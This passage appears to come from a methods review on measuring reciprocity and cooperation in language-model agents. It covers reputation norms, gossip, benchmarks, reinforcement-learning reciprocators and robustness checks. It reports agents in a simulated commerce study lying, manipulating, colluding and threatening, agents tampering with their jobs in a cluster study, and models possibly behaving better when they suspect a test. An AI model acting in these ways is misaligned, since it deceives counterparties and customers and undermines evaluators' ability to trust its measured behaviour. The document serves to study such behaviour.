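The promise of privacy also matters, because a selfish agent has a reason to give if later donors will see its choice. Whom it should give to depends on the norm it expects those donors to use. If it expects them to use image scoring, it should help everyone, including Ana, and its discrimination score would be zero.

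A population's overall rate of giving is a poor substitute for this measure, as cooperation rates are in repeated games. Agents give the most when they help everyone, so the population with the most cooperation may contain no agents that respond to reputation.

### How models judge others

Pires and colleagues tested how 21 models, from Llama 2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, all now superseded, judge others' behavior. They wrote 43,200 short stories in which a donor helps or refuses a recipient. Each prompt told the model its own earlier opinion of the recipient and asked whether the donor was "good" or "bad". Because the stories covered every combination of action and reputation, differences in the answers reflect how the models used that information.

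Every model except Llama 2 7B generally approved of helping good recipients and disapproved of refusing them. Most also approved of helping bad recipients but varied in whether they blamed a donor for refusing, which puts them between image scoring and simple standing. Within most model families, newer and larger versions were closer to simple standing. Llama 3.3 70B was the only model close to stern-judging. The answers also shifted with the names in the story, the gender and region those names suggested, and most of all the kind of help the recipient needed.

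Pires and colleagues simulated what would happen if people adopted these judgements. Donors always helped, never helped or helped only recipients with good reputations, and more successful strategies spread. When recipients gained five times what donors gave up and people agreed on everyone's reputation, donors helped in about 96 percent of encounters under stern-judging, 75 percent under simple standing, 51 percent under image scoring and 24 percent under shunning.

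The ranking changed when people kept their opinions private. Llama 3.3 70B's norm then led to almost no cooperation, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's, which is close to image scoring, still sustained a moderate amount. If two observers disagree about a recipient, stern judging makes them disagree about the donor too, whatever the donor does. Image scoring ignores the recipient's reputation, so the disagreement doesn't spread. So a model that uses image scoring isn't necessarily judging badly.

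*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory of indirect reciprocity to public goods games with three players, where an observer judges each player in light of the other two players' reputations. A norm for this game has 12 entries. Wei and colleagues searched all possible norms and found 128 that kept cooperation high even when contributing was barely worthwhile for the group. All 128 approve of contributing when both other players are good, and all allow a good player to withhold its contribution when exactly one of the others is bad.

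They then asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge each of the 12 cases 50 times. With a basic prompt, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding in almost every case, much as image scoring would. They also tested two longer prompts, one describing the leading eight and one explaining that the aim was to sustain cooperation and deter free riding. These made the models more willing to approve of withholding, mainly when both other players were bad. When only one was bad, the models still approved of withholding in a minority of cases. Wei and colleagues conclude that current models are "overly forgiving" and could be unreliable at preventing exploitation.

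The models were forgiving towards free riders but strict towards players who withheld help from them. There is a decent argument for this strictness, since withholding a contribution from a group with one good and one bad co-player hurts both, and a judge might reasonably object to penalising the innocent one. The theory favours withholding because it stops free riders from spreading, but it assumes that everyone shares the same opinion of each player. The simulations by Pires and colleagues are a reason to doubt that withholding would still be good advice if opinions were private.

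The wording may also have pushed the models towards image scoring. Wei and colleagues labelled the two actions X and Y to keep them neutral, but described X as choosing to "voluntarily shoulder a personal burden to enable a shared group outcome". They then asked the models whether the action was acceptable, rather than whether the player deserved a good reputation. The longer prompts also included an explicit statement that withholding can be acceptable, so some of the shift may be the models simply following the prompt.

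Newer models were moving towards simple standing in the study that used everyday stories about two people, but GPT-5 resembled image scoring in the study that used an abstract game with three. Running GPT-5 on the stories would show whether the results differ because the models changed or only because the task did.

### What models do when others can gossip

Vallinder and Hughes's *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), an early study of giving, had models play the donation game with copies of themselves. According to *CoopEval*, donors saw only what the recipient did in the previous round and similar information about the recipient's earlier partners. The game also had a fixed number of rounds, so a selfish player reasoning backwards from the last round would never give.

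Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, removed the game's fixed end and prompted each agent to pursue its own long-term benefit. Players alternated between donor and recipient, and no pair met twice. In one condition, only the two players involved knew what the donor had done. In the other, the recipient posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones after each decision, and later donors could read all the messages.

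A little algebra shows why the messages should matter to a selfish agent. Let γ be the value of a point next round relative to a point now. A donor that keeps helping, among others who do the same, pays c this round, receives b in the next, pays c again in the one after, and so on. The total is worth

(γb − c) / (1 − γ²).

If a donor refuses to help, and every later donor hears about it and refuses in turn, the first donor gets 0 from then on. Helping is therefore worthwhile when γ is at least c/b. Without the messages, later donors can't react to a refusal, so helping is never worthwhile.

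The table shows how often donors helped, in percent, with standard errors in brackets where they are not zero.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | 0 | 94 (2) |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36 (8) | 99 (1) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 (3) | 60 (22) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 (3) |
| Kimi K2 | 0 | 73 (16) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0 | 69 (24) |
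| o4-mini | 0 | 98 (2) |

Gossip clearly raised cooperation. The size of the effect is uncertain for some models, because each figure comes from only five runs and each agent made just four donor decisions. The standard errors for Gemini and Qwen are so large that cooperation must have been nearly complete in some runs and rare in others.

The pattern also looks strategic. In games with a known end, where giving can't benefit the giver, the reasoning models mostly refused to give even with gossip, while some of the chat models kept giving. Cooperation generally rose when the prompt placed more value on future rounds, especially in the reasoning models.

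But these rates don't show that the agents discriminated between recipients by reputation. When DeepSeek's reasoning model helped in every round, no donor met a recipient that had refused anyone, so its discrimination score is undefined. Gossip both tells donors about their recipients and exposes the donors' own choices, so an agent that ignored messages about others but wanted a good reputation would also start helping when gossip began. An experimenter could separate these effects by letting some donors read messages without having their own choices reported, and reporting the choices of other donors that can't read messages.

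Zhu and colleagues came closer to measuring discrimination when they added an agent that always refused to help and never posted messages. Other agents helped it less as encounters with it accumulated. Discrimination would produce this decline, but so could the agent's silence. The recipient writes the message about the donor, so helping a silent recipient earns no public credit. A selfish donor might stop helping such an agent even if it had always helped others. A silent agent that always helped would be a simple control.

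They also added pairs of colluding agents that never helped anyone but praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the colluders, apparently because they checked the messages against their own experience.

How the experimenter presents a reputation also affects cooperation. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents had been told which number was good. Even when told, several models did worse than with full messages. A test of discrimination should therefore describe what the recipient did, since a weak response to a bare label could mean only that the model didn't know how to read it.

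### Reputation compared with other ways to sustain cooperation

*CoopEval* tested six models in four games: a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game with simultaneous moves, and the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers undercut each other's prices. It compared single rounds with several arrangements that can give players a reason to cooperate.

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again, with an 80 percent chance of another round each time.
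- **Reputation:** players change partners every round and see the new partner's last three rounds. A fuller version adds the records of the partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediator:** players can let an outside program choose for them. It might cooperate if everyone delegates to it and defect otherwise.
- **Contract:** players agree in advance on payments that depend on what each one does.

In the benchmark's prisoner's dilemma, a player that defects against a cooperator gets 3 points instead of 2, and the cooperator gets 0. If a contract requires a lone defector to give the cooperator 2 points, the defector ends with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

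The benchmark reports average earnings on a scale where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 100 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average earnings |
|---|---|
| Single round | 7 |
| Repetition | 59 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32 |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 23 |
| Mediator | 70 |
| Contract | 80 |

A selfish player can cooperate under a mediator or contract without responding to anything its partner did earlier, so high earnings there are not evidence of reciprocity. In the single-round games, every model was instructed to maximise its own points, which defecting does. The five more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, nearly always defected, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. This shows that the newer models follow the instruction, but not what they would do without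 it.

The lower score for the fuller records is surprising in theory, because a player needs to know about a partner's earlier partners to tell a justified refusal from a selfish one. Most of the gap comes from the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the fuller records did better under two of the five combinations of settings that *CoopEval* tested and worse under the other three. According to *CoopEval*'s summary of human studies, people also seem to rely on simple records of what someone did, as in image scoring.

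Players responded to bad records, defecting 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet. Partners had no record only in the opening round, so this difference may reflect a decline in cooperation after the start rather than a failure to reward good behaviour.

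These figures also don't isolate indirect reciprocity. Partners changed at random, so players could meet again, and in the benchmark's example prompt the agent faces the same partner as in the previous round. A defection there could be retaliation for how that partner treated the agent. Preventing repeat meetings would rule this out, and switching to a donation game would remove the need to guess the partner's next move.

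Strategic concern for reputation doesn't explain the results well either. A player protecting its reputation should cooperate more when another round is more likely. But as the chance of another round rose from 70 to 80 to 90 percent, average earnings in the prisoner's dilemma with simple records fell from 1.54 to 1.41 to 1.32 points, where 1 means everyone defected and 2 means everyone cooperated. Zhu and colleagues found the opposite trend, so how agents respond to the chance of another round may depend on the models or on how the prompt describes that chance.

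### Helping because one was helped

*CoopEval* finds that reputation works less well than repetition, and contrasts this with a 2001 human experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues in which people tended to give more under indirect than direct reciprocity. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because that experiment studied upstream reciprocity, in which someone who has received help goes on to help a third person, regardless of that person's record.

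Upstream reciprocity therefore needs its own score. The test first randomly assigns the agent to a real encounter in which an unrelated participant either helps it or refuses to. The agent then meets a new recipient with no record. The score is the agent's rate of giving after being helped minus its rate after being refused help.

Being helped also makes the agent richer, and a richer agent may give more to anyone. In a control version, the agent gets the same 6 points from a random draw, and only what it gives after real help beyond what it gives in the control counts as upstream reciprocity. Having the first participant help in a different form would again guard against copying.

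Ordinary donation games can make it hard to tell the two kinds of indirect reciprocity apart. In the game that Zhu and colleagues used, every recipient became a donor in the next round, so a donor that gave may have been responding to its new partner's reputation or to the help it had just received (upstream reciprocity). Upstream reciprocity can't have started the cooperation in the six sets of agents that never gave when there was no gossip, because none of them had received any help. It could still have kept cooperation going once gossip had started it. One could check this by comparing donors that had just received help with donors that had just been refused, where the messages about their new recipients were similar.

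## Measuring reciprocity where no move is labelled as cooperation

In a donation game, the experimenter decides in advance that paying counts as help. Agents that trade, share a computer cluster or explore a simulated world have no action labelled "help". They send messages, queue jobs and move around, and whether these actions help a partner depends on the circumstances.

In Coins, a simple computer game, two players walk around a grid where coins of two colours appear. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. A step to the left might be harmless or the start of an attempt to take the other player's coin. Intentions are even harder to judge in Cleanup, where apples grow only if someone keeps a river clean. A player that never cleans could be free riding, or it could be picking apples as its half of a sensible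 division of labour.

An experimenter therefore needs a way to score helpfulness before testing for reciprocity. The score can be an estimate of how an act changes the partner's earnings, a judge's verdict on the act, or a count of particular events in a log.

### Estimating an act's effect

In a simulator, the experimenter can save the game just before an act and run it forward many times, both with that act and with a reference act. The score is

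helpfulness = partner's average earnings after the act − partner's average earnings after the reference act.

Suppose a player takes its partner's coin, and the reference act is to leave the coin alone. The score is −3 if the partner would otherwise have collected the coin, because the partner loses 2 points and misses out on 1. The score is −2 if the partner would never have reached it.

*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) uses a related score to build a version of tit-for-tat for such games. Agents first trained by trial and error learned to grab every coin when rewarded only for their own points, but to take only their own colour when rewarded for both players' points. The tit-for-tat agent starts with this cooperative policy. When its partner departs from the policy, the agent simulates the game with and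 without the departure and adds the partner's gain to a running total. Once the total passes a threshold, the agent plays selfishly for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, then returns to cooperation.

They compared this agent with a version of grim trigger that defects forever as soon as its partner takes any action the cooperative policy would not have taken. The table shows average points in Coins.

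| Agent | Earnings against its own type | Partner's gain from always cooperating instead of always defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 68 | −41 |
| Always selfish | 2 | −58 |
| Tit-for-tat, based on value | 63 | 33 |
| Grim trigger, based on actions | 2 | −59 |

Grim trigger did as badly as pure selfishness, even when paired with another grim trigger player. Two cooperative players can take different routes to the same coins, and grim trigger treats the difference as a defection. An experimenter who compared a language model's actions with a list of "cooperative" moves could also mistake cooperation for defection.

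The score that Lerer and Peysakhovich used, however, measures what the partner gained instead of what the agent lost. If a partner gave up 1 point to destroy 3 of the agent's, the partner's running total would fall by 1, just as it would if the partner had given up that point to help the agent. The effect on the recipient is a better measure of help and harm.

### Agents trained to reciprocate

Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained agents to reciprocate instead of programming when they should switch. A selfish "innovator" played with one or more "imitators", which received extra reward for matching the innovator's recent "niceness". For some imitators, a neural network estimated niceness from how much each action changed the other player's expected reward. Others used a hand-written measure, such as how much waste the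 innovator had removed from the river.

In Cleanup, groups of one innovator and four imitators earned far more than groups of five selfish agents. Imitators trained only to copy the innovator's general behaviour brought no improvement, so ordinary copying doesn't explain the result. The innovators cooperated strategically. When Eccles and colleagues kept training copies of an innovator without imitators, contributions quickly fell.

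They also measured how strongly the agents influenced each other. With the hand-written measure, the innovator's influence on imitators was 0.97, compared with at most 0.30 for other pairs. With the learned measure, it was 0.35, not far above the 0.27 between purely selfish agents. Neither figure shows whether the imitators helped those who helped them, since an agent that did the opposite of its partner would also be strongly influenced.

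In Coins, the learned measure distinguished theft from other acts. Picking up the wrong coin scored −0.35 on average, while other acts scored nearly zero. But −0.35 seems small, given that the victim immediately loses 2 points. Part of the reason may be that the network compares each act with what the innovator usually does in that situation. If a player always steals when it can, its victim's expected earnings already include the loss, so the theft scores zero. To compare partners, an experimenter should use the same reference act for all of them.

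Later work also kept a running balance. In *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024), an agent tracks how much its partner has raised or lowered the agent's expected earnings. It receives extra reward in proportion to that balance multiplied by the agent's own effect on the partner. If the partner has helped by 4 points overall, an act that helps the partner by 2 gives a product of 8. Harming a partner that has done harm also gives a positive product, so the agent learns to return both help and harm.

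*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that does not need to know its partner's rewards. The agent scores each of the partner's acts by how much less it is worth to the agent than a cooperative act would have been. It keeps a running total of these scores and switches to a hostile policy for a while when the total gets too high. The total can't fall below zero, so a partner can't build up credit by being helpful, which makes the agent a test case for negative reciprocity more than for gratitude.

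In a prisoner's dilemma where two cooperators earn a total of 6 points, two agents trained with a standard method earned a total of 2. When one of them played the switching agent instead, the total rose to 5.99. The results were less clear in a small version of Cleanup, where players can also "zap" each other out of the game for a few rounds. Average total earnings were 14 for two standard agents, 16 when one played the switching agent, and 18 when it played a version that always cooperated. Each pairing was run only five times and the results varied a lot, so these differences could be due to chance. Morri and colleagues point out that this game has no single form of defection, and that zapping a partner also stops it from cleaning.

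All of these agents reciprocate because their designers programmed them to or rewarded them for it. The experiments provide useful ways to score behaviour, but they are not evidence that language models reciprocate. Simulating the future also takes much more computation with language models, because every simulated step requires new calls to the model.

### Using a model as the judge

A judge can score behaviour that is hard to simulate, such as business correspondence. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,583 emails between language-model agents running competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled an email "misaligned" if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat. A program then checked factual claims against the simulator's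 records. In total, 12.6 percent of emails were misaligned.

An email was more likely to be misaligned if at least one of the last five emails from the same counterparty had been misaligned. The odds were 1.65 times as high (95 percent interval 1.25 to 2.18). If 12 percent of emails would otherwise be misaligned, that increase in the odds would bring the share to about 18 percent.

This association comes from observational data, so something else could have caused both emails. Two agents arguing over a confusing delivery, for instance, might both make false claims without either reacting to the other's dishonesty. An agent's own earlier misconduct might also have provoked the counterparty's. When Li and colleagues compared each agent with its own usual behaviour, the odds ratio was still 1.42 (1.06 to 1.89), so the result isn't just due to some agents being more dishonest than others. The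 association also remained when they accounted for the agent's own earlier misconduct. But neither check rules out a dispute that affects both sides at once. Randomly assigning whether the counterparty's email contains a false claim would make such disputes equally common in both groups on average. Li and colleagues do not claim causation and call for studies that intervene in this way.

Even a causal effect might not reflect retaliation. About 21 percent of the misaligned emails involved collusion, and an agent that accepts a price-fixing offer is helping its counterparty at the customers' expense. About 65 percent contained false claims, which an agent could make by repeating its counterparty's mistakes. To measure reciprocity, the judge would have to record whom each email helps or harms, as well as whether it breaks a rule.

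The result also depends on the judge's accuracy. The judge agreed with one of the researchers on 92 percent of 50 test emails, but most of those emails were harmless. The reported error rates imply that it caught only 4 of the 7 that the researcher considered misaligned. Random misses would usually weaken an association between the earlier email and the reply, but a judge that misreads a whole exchange in the same way can create one, because the same mistake affects both. The odds ratio was still 1.58 when Li and colleagues counted only earlier emails with verified false claims or explicit collusion, which makes a shared misreading a less likely explanation. In a randomised experiment, the judge should score the reply without knowing which kind of partner the agent had.

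### Counting help in a log

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) counts what agents give up in two of its settings, instead of using a judge. In the first, an agent has six jobs on a shared computer cluster and just enough time to finish them. A second agent arrives with six much shorter jobs, none of which can finish unless the first agent gives up a slot. In the second, one agent holds all the capacity for running software tests and can transfer some to an agent that has none.

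| Model | Share of its own jobs given up | Sessions in which it gave test capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.7% | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.0% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.4% | 86% |
| Grok 4.3 | 33.9% | 88% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.5% | 98% |

Log-based scores can also be misleading. One agent released two jobs but still finished all six, so counting every release as help would have given it credit for giving up nothing. Some agents also tampered with their jobs, and Cassel and colleagues excluded 46 of 500 cluster sessions that failed their checks. The amount of help also depended on whether the recipient asked. Grok asked in 23 percent of its sessions as the recipient and received the least help, while the other models each asked in at least 86 percent.

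These figures measure giving, not reciprocity, because the recipient hasn't helped or harmed the agent beforehand. They are closer to a dictator-game baseline. In the test-capacity setting, giving may not even show generosity. The capacity needed for one and a half of the agent's own batches of tests can clear all 12 of the recipient's batches, so an agent that only maximized the total work done would also give. Cassel and colleagues leave reciprocity to future research.

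### Setting the partner's helpfulness at random

The cluster setting would need only an earlier stage to become a test of reciprocity.

1. The agent has four results that need checking. A scripted partner checks between 0 and 4 of them, with the number drawn at random, and sends the same neutral messages whatever the number.
2. The partner then needs slots on the cluster, and the agent holds all of them. The agent knows that the two will not meet again.
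3. The log records how many of its six jobs the agent gives up.
4. In a control version, an automatic service checks the results and the partner has no part in it. This shows whether the agent gives more simply because it has less work left.

Checking results and giving up jobs are different kinds of help, so copying is less likely. The table shows invented results for one agent.

| Results checked | Jobs given up if the partner checked them | Jobs given up if the service checked them |
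|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.4 |

The fitted slope is 0.37 jobs per result when the partner does the checking and 0.05 when the service does. The difference of 0.32 is the response to the partner's help. The first row also suggests some negative reciprocity, since the agent gives less to a partner that could have helped and didn't than to one that had no part in the checking.

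The experimenter should plot the agent's giving against the number drawn rather than a later estimate of the partner's helpfulness, because the agent's behaviour can't affect the draw. The same applies in a world like Cleanup, where the experimenter could randomly set how often a scripted partner cleans the river.

A straight line may not fit well, because the response to the partner levels off after three results. In *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, Pant and Yu (2026) propose a curve that also levels off, tanh(κx), where x is how far the partner's recent behaviour departs from a baseline and κ sets how sharply the agent reacts. Their model assumes that a scale of cooperation already exists, so it can describe the response only once behaviour has been scored by some other method.

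If the number of jobs given up has a standard deviation of 2, then running 40 sessions for each cell of the table (400 per model) gives each slope a standard error of 0.1 and the difference between the slopes a standard error of about 0.14. A difference of 0.32 would be barely distinguishable from chance. The cluster is still a better starting point than the test-capacity setting, where four of the five models already gave to their partner in at least 86 percent of sessions and so had little room to reward a helpful partner by giving more often.

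## Checking that the score survives changes of wording, payoff and model version

A reciprocity index of 0.7 describes how one model answered one prompt, but readers usually take it for a disposition that the model would also show next month, with different wording and different amounts at stake. To support that reading, a score has to repeat when the experimenter reruns the test, stay steady under changes that shouldn't matter, and move under changes that should. The third check is essential because an agent that gives 10 tokens whatever it reads would pass the first two.

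| Change to the test | What a reciprocity score should do |
|---|---|
| Same prompt and same dated model, some weeks later | Stay the same |
| All payoffs multiplied by 10 | Stay the same |
| New neutral labels, a new order of options or a paraphrase | Stay the same |
| A die chooses the partner's act | Fall towards zero |
| Returning help costs more | Fall or stay the same, but not rise |
| The agent learns that this round is the last | Fall if the reciprocity is strategic, otherwise stay the same |

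Two scores count as the same if they differ by no more than sampling error. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* includes a small retest. Han and colleagues ran Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite a second time at four payoff sizes, and its cooperation rate changed by 0.2, 1.4, 0.2 and 3.8 percentage points. This is good repeatability, but the retest covered only one model and measured cooperation rather than reciprocity.

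### Multiplying every payoff by the same number

Rescaling the payoffs is an unusually clear check because theory predicts that behaviour should not change at all. If defecting earns more when the payoffs are 5 and 3, it also earns more when they are 50 and 30.

Han and colleagues built this check into the repeated prisoner's dilemma games described earlier, which they presented as the usual story of two suspects under interrogation. They multiplied the baseline penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10 by each of ten numbers from 0.01 to 1,000. The experiment used 10,000 pairs of agents and covered five languages and four pairings of assigned personalities, with ten repetitions. The table shows cooperation rates in percent.

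| Model | Penalties × 0.01 | × 1 | × 1,000 | Gap between highest and lowest of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7 | 45.2 | 40.1 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8 | 57.6 | 65.3 | 24.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2 | 77.4 | 68.2 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.6 | 41.6 | 41.1 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4 | 80.9 | 86.5 | 63.6 |

All five models failed the check. Part of the gap is noise because the gap can't be negative, and sampling error alone would probably produce about 5 of Claude's 8 points. But when Han and colleagues shuffled the payoff labels among the games, gaps as large as the real ones almost never appeared (p = 0.0025 for Claude and 0.0005 for the others).

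The largest changes came at small payoffs. Grok cooperated in 44 percent of rounds when the largest penalty was 1, and in about 82 percent when it was 2.5. Showing an extra decimal place in the prompt changed Gemini's cooperation by only about one percentage point, so the number of decimal places doesn't seem to be the reason, at least for Gemini.

The prediction of no change assumes that the agent cares only about the penalties. An agent that also had a fixed dislike of betraying its partner could reasonably cooperate more when the penalties are tiny, but GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok cooperated less.

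A cooperation rate can also shift without any change in how an agent responds to its partner. In four of the five models, the opening move, made before there is anything to respond to, varied more across payoff sizes than later moves did. The opening figures are based on fewer decisions, however. Experimenters should therefore recalculate the reciprocity score itself at two or more payoff sizes.

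The payoffs changed the effect of the assigned personalities. Claude cooperated 21 points more often when the prompt said "You are cooperative" than when it said "You are selfish", but when no penalty exceeded 1, it cooperated 22 points less often. The effect reversed in the same way for Gemini. Grok and Qwen cooperated more under the selfish instruction at every payoff size. Han and colleagues suggest these two may have taken "cooperative" to mean cooperating with the interrogators.

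### Translated prompts

Han and colleagues took their prompts unchanged from an earlier framework, FAIRGAME. The Arabic and Chinese translations are seriously flawed because they list the outcomes as penalties but tell the agent to maximise its reward. An agent that treated the penalties as points would do better by choosing the option that counts as cooperation, whatever the other agent did (10 against 6, or 2 against 0). At the baseline payoffs, Claude did cooperate most in those two languages, but GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated least in them.

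The fault is the same at every payoff size, so comparisons across payoffs within a language still hold. Differences between languages are much harder to interpret. They also appear where the prompts don't have this fault. GPT-5.4 Nano, for example, cooperated in 86 percent of rounds in English and 55 percent in French. Sensitivity to the payoffs also varied by language. Grok's gap ranged from 38 points in Chinese to 86 in English.

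An experimenter who translates a prompt should have a second person translate it back, and should ask the comprehension questions in every language. If a model can't correctly identify in Arabic which option reduces its payoff less, its Arabic reciprocity score isn't worth reporting.

### One added sentence

No theorem covers wording, so experimenters have to judge whether a sentence should change a model's moves. Pal and colleagues added nine sentences to their basic prompt, one at a time, and asked the models for their moves again. The table shows five of these sentences.

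| Added sentence | How the models then played |
|---|---|
| "Maximize your own number of points." | Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o almost always defected, Llama played grim trigger, and GPT-5 played a noisy win-stay, lose-shift |
| "Think about winning." | Much the same |
| "Try to get more points than the other agent." | Llama played grim trigger and the other four always defected |
| "Think about fair outcomes." | All five played something close to Forgiver |
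| "Play like a pro." | Claude switched to win-stay, lose-shift and Llama to grim trigger, while the other three barely changed |

The first sentence matters most because it looks harmless. The basic prompt already defined the final reward as the total number of points, but adding the instruction would reduce Claude Sonnet 4's reciprocity from 0.50 to about zero. Constant defection isn't a good way to maximise points, since two agents that always defect each earn 1 point a round instead of the 3 they would earn by cooperating. *CoopEval* gave its models a similar instruction, so its scores are not comparable with those from Pal and colleagues' basic prompt.

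A change in score is less of a problem when the agent is responding to an instruction such as "Think about fair outcomes". An agent that follows instructions should behave differently when its instructions change, and the experimenter only has to report the score as specific to that prompt.

The models did worse when the change should have mattered. Only Gemini and GPT-5 adjusted in the expected direction when the chance of the game ending rose. Llama switched from generous tit-for-tat to grim trigger as soon as the prompt mentioned a chance of ending, then played grim trigger whether that chance was 1 percent or 50 percent. GPT-4o also changed its play at the first mention, and its cooperation after mutual defection then rose and fell without a clear pattern.

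Results were better when Pal and colleagues raised the cost of cooperating. GPT-5 moved from Forgiver towards constant defection, and Gemini moved from win-stay, lose-shift to a version of grim trigger that often defects first. Llama's cooperation still went up and down as the cost rose. With 50 answers per situation, some of those reversals may be noise.

### New versions of a model

A developer can keep a model's family name from one version to the next while changing everything else about it. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* compares several generations under the same design.

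| Model | Cooperation rate (%) | Reciprocity index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3 | 48.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 15.1 | 29.1 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5 | 42.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8 | 83.3 |

OpenAI's small models became far less cooperative, while Google's became far more so. Affonso reports that OpenAI's fell from 50.3 to 1.5 percent, but those figures come from a Mini model and a smaller Nano model. Between models of the same size, cooperation fell by 44 percentage points for Mini and about 14 for Nano.

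Defection rose from 49.7 percent of rounds with GPT-4o Mini to 93.7 percent with GPT-5 Mini, which is slightly less than double. Affonso also warns that a company making this upgrade would get a model that defects 33 times as often, but 33 is the factor by which cooperation fell from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano.

Cooperation and reciprocity don't always rise and fall together. Between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1 Mini, cooperation fell by 12 points while the reciprocity index rose by 8. The newer model cooperated slightly less after its partner cooperated and much less after its partner defected. Habit can also raise the index, so a better test is needed to tell whether this rise reflects reciprocity.

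Cooperation also does not consistently rise or fall from one model version to the next. Among the larger models, which played only scripted partners, GPT-5.3 cooperated 23.0 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 48.4 percent, while Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56.2 percent of the time and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 35.7 percent. Neither Affonso, Han and colleagues nor Pal and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon, and older scores are a poor guide to those models because the shifts between neighbouring versions are so large.

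### Recognising the game or the test

A score can also be stable because the model reproduces a memorized textbook answer. Pal and colleagues avoided the usual vocabulary of the prisoner's dilemma, but their prompt still used its standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The models' written reasoning in Affonso's games suggests that they apply game theory to such prompts. GPT-5 Nano used the word "equilibrium" 2.7 times per 1,000 words, Gemini 3 Pro 1.5 times and Claude Opus 4.6 0.9 times. These counts cover all 38 games, including auctions, so they don't show that recognizing a game changed any decision to cooperate. Affonso planned versions with cover stories, which would have been more informative, but did not run them at scale.

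A disguised-game check would work as follows.

1. Write a textbook version and at least three disguises with the same incentives but unfamiliar stories and payoffs, such as 47, 31, 14 and 6. In one disguise, two agents could each decide whether to release idle memory that the other needs.
2. Measure the reciprocity index in each version. If the textbook version stands apart from all the disguises, recognition is a likely reason.
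3. Add a decoy that keeps the textbook wording but makes the textbook answer wrong. Suppose that whenever only one player defects, both get 2 points, while mutual cooperation still earns 3 each and mutual defection 1. Cooperating now earns more whatever the partner does. A model that defects in a single round of this game, when told to maximise its points, is probably answering the familiar game instead of the one in the prompt.
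4. In separate calls, ask the model whether the prompt resembles a known experiment. The question doesn't belong in the same call, where it could alter the choice, as questions about emotions raised punishment.

The same game has to be presented through several stories because each story brings its own norms. For example, people who share a computer may have obligations to each other that two prisoners don't.

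A model that doesn't recognise the game might still suspect a test and behave better than it would in real use. The experimenter can put the choice inside a longer job, like the shared cluster described earlier, and vary whether the prompt mentions that researchers will read the log. If the mention changes the score, an unprompted suspicion could change it too. If the score stays the same, the model may already have assumed that someone was watching, so this check can't rule the problem out.

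### How many calls to make

The 95 percent confidence interval for a difference between two rates is approximately

difference ± 1.96 × √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂).

For separate calls, n is the number of calls and s² is p(1 − p), where p is the rate. For repeated games, n is the number of games and s is the standard deviation of the cooperation rate across games.

When two model versions are compared, the confidence interval for the difference depends on whether games or rounds are treated as independent. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56.2 percent of the time on average over 61 games, with a standard deviation of 35.4 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 35.7 percent over 56 games, with a standard deviation of 38.8 points. The difference is 20.5 points, with a standard error of √(35.4²/61 + 38.8²/56), or 6.9, which gives a 95 percent interval of 7 to 34 points. Treating the 1,170 rounds as independent would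 give an interval of 15 to 26 points, which is far too narrow.

With separate calls and rates near 50 percent, the margins of error are as follows.

| Calls per situation | Difference between two rates | Difference between two reciprocity indices |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ± 20 points | ± 28 points |
| 200 | ± 10 points | ± 14 points |
| 800 | ± 5 points | ± 7 points |

The intervals in the last column are wider because each index is a difference between two rates. A non-significant difference from 50 calls is not evidence that a score is stable. Before testing whether a score survives a change, an experimenter should decide the largest difference in the score that would be too small to matter, and claim that it survived only if the whole interval lies within that limit.

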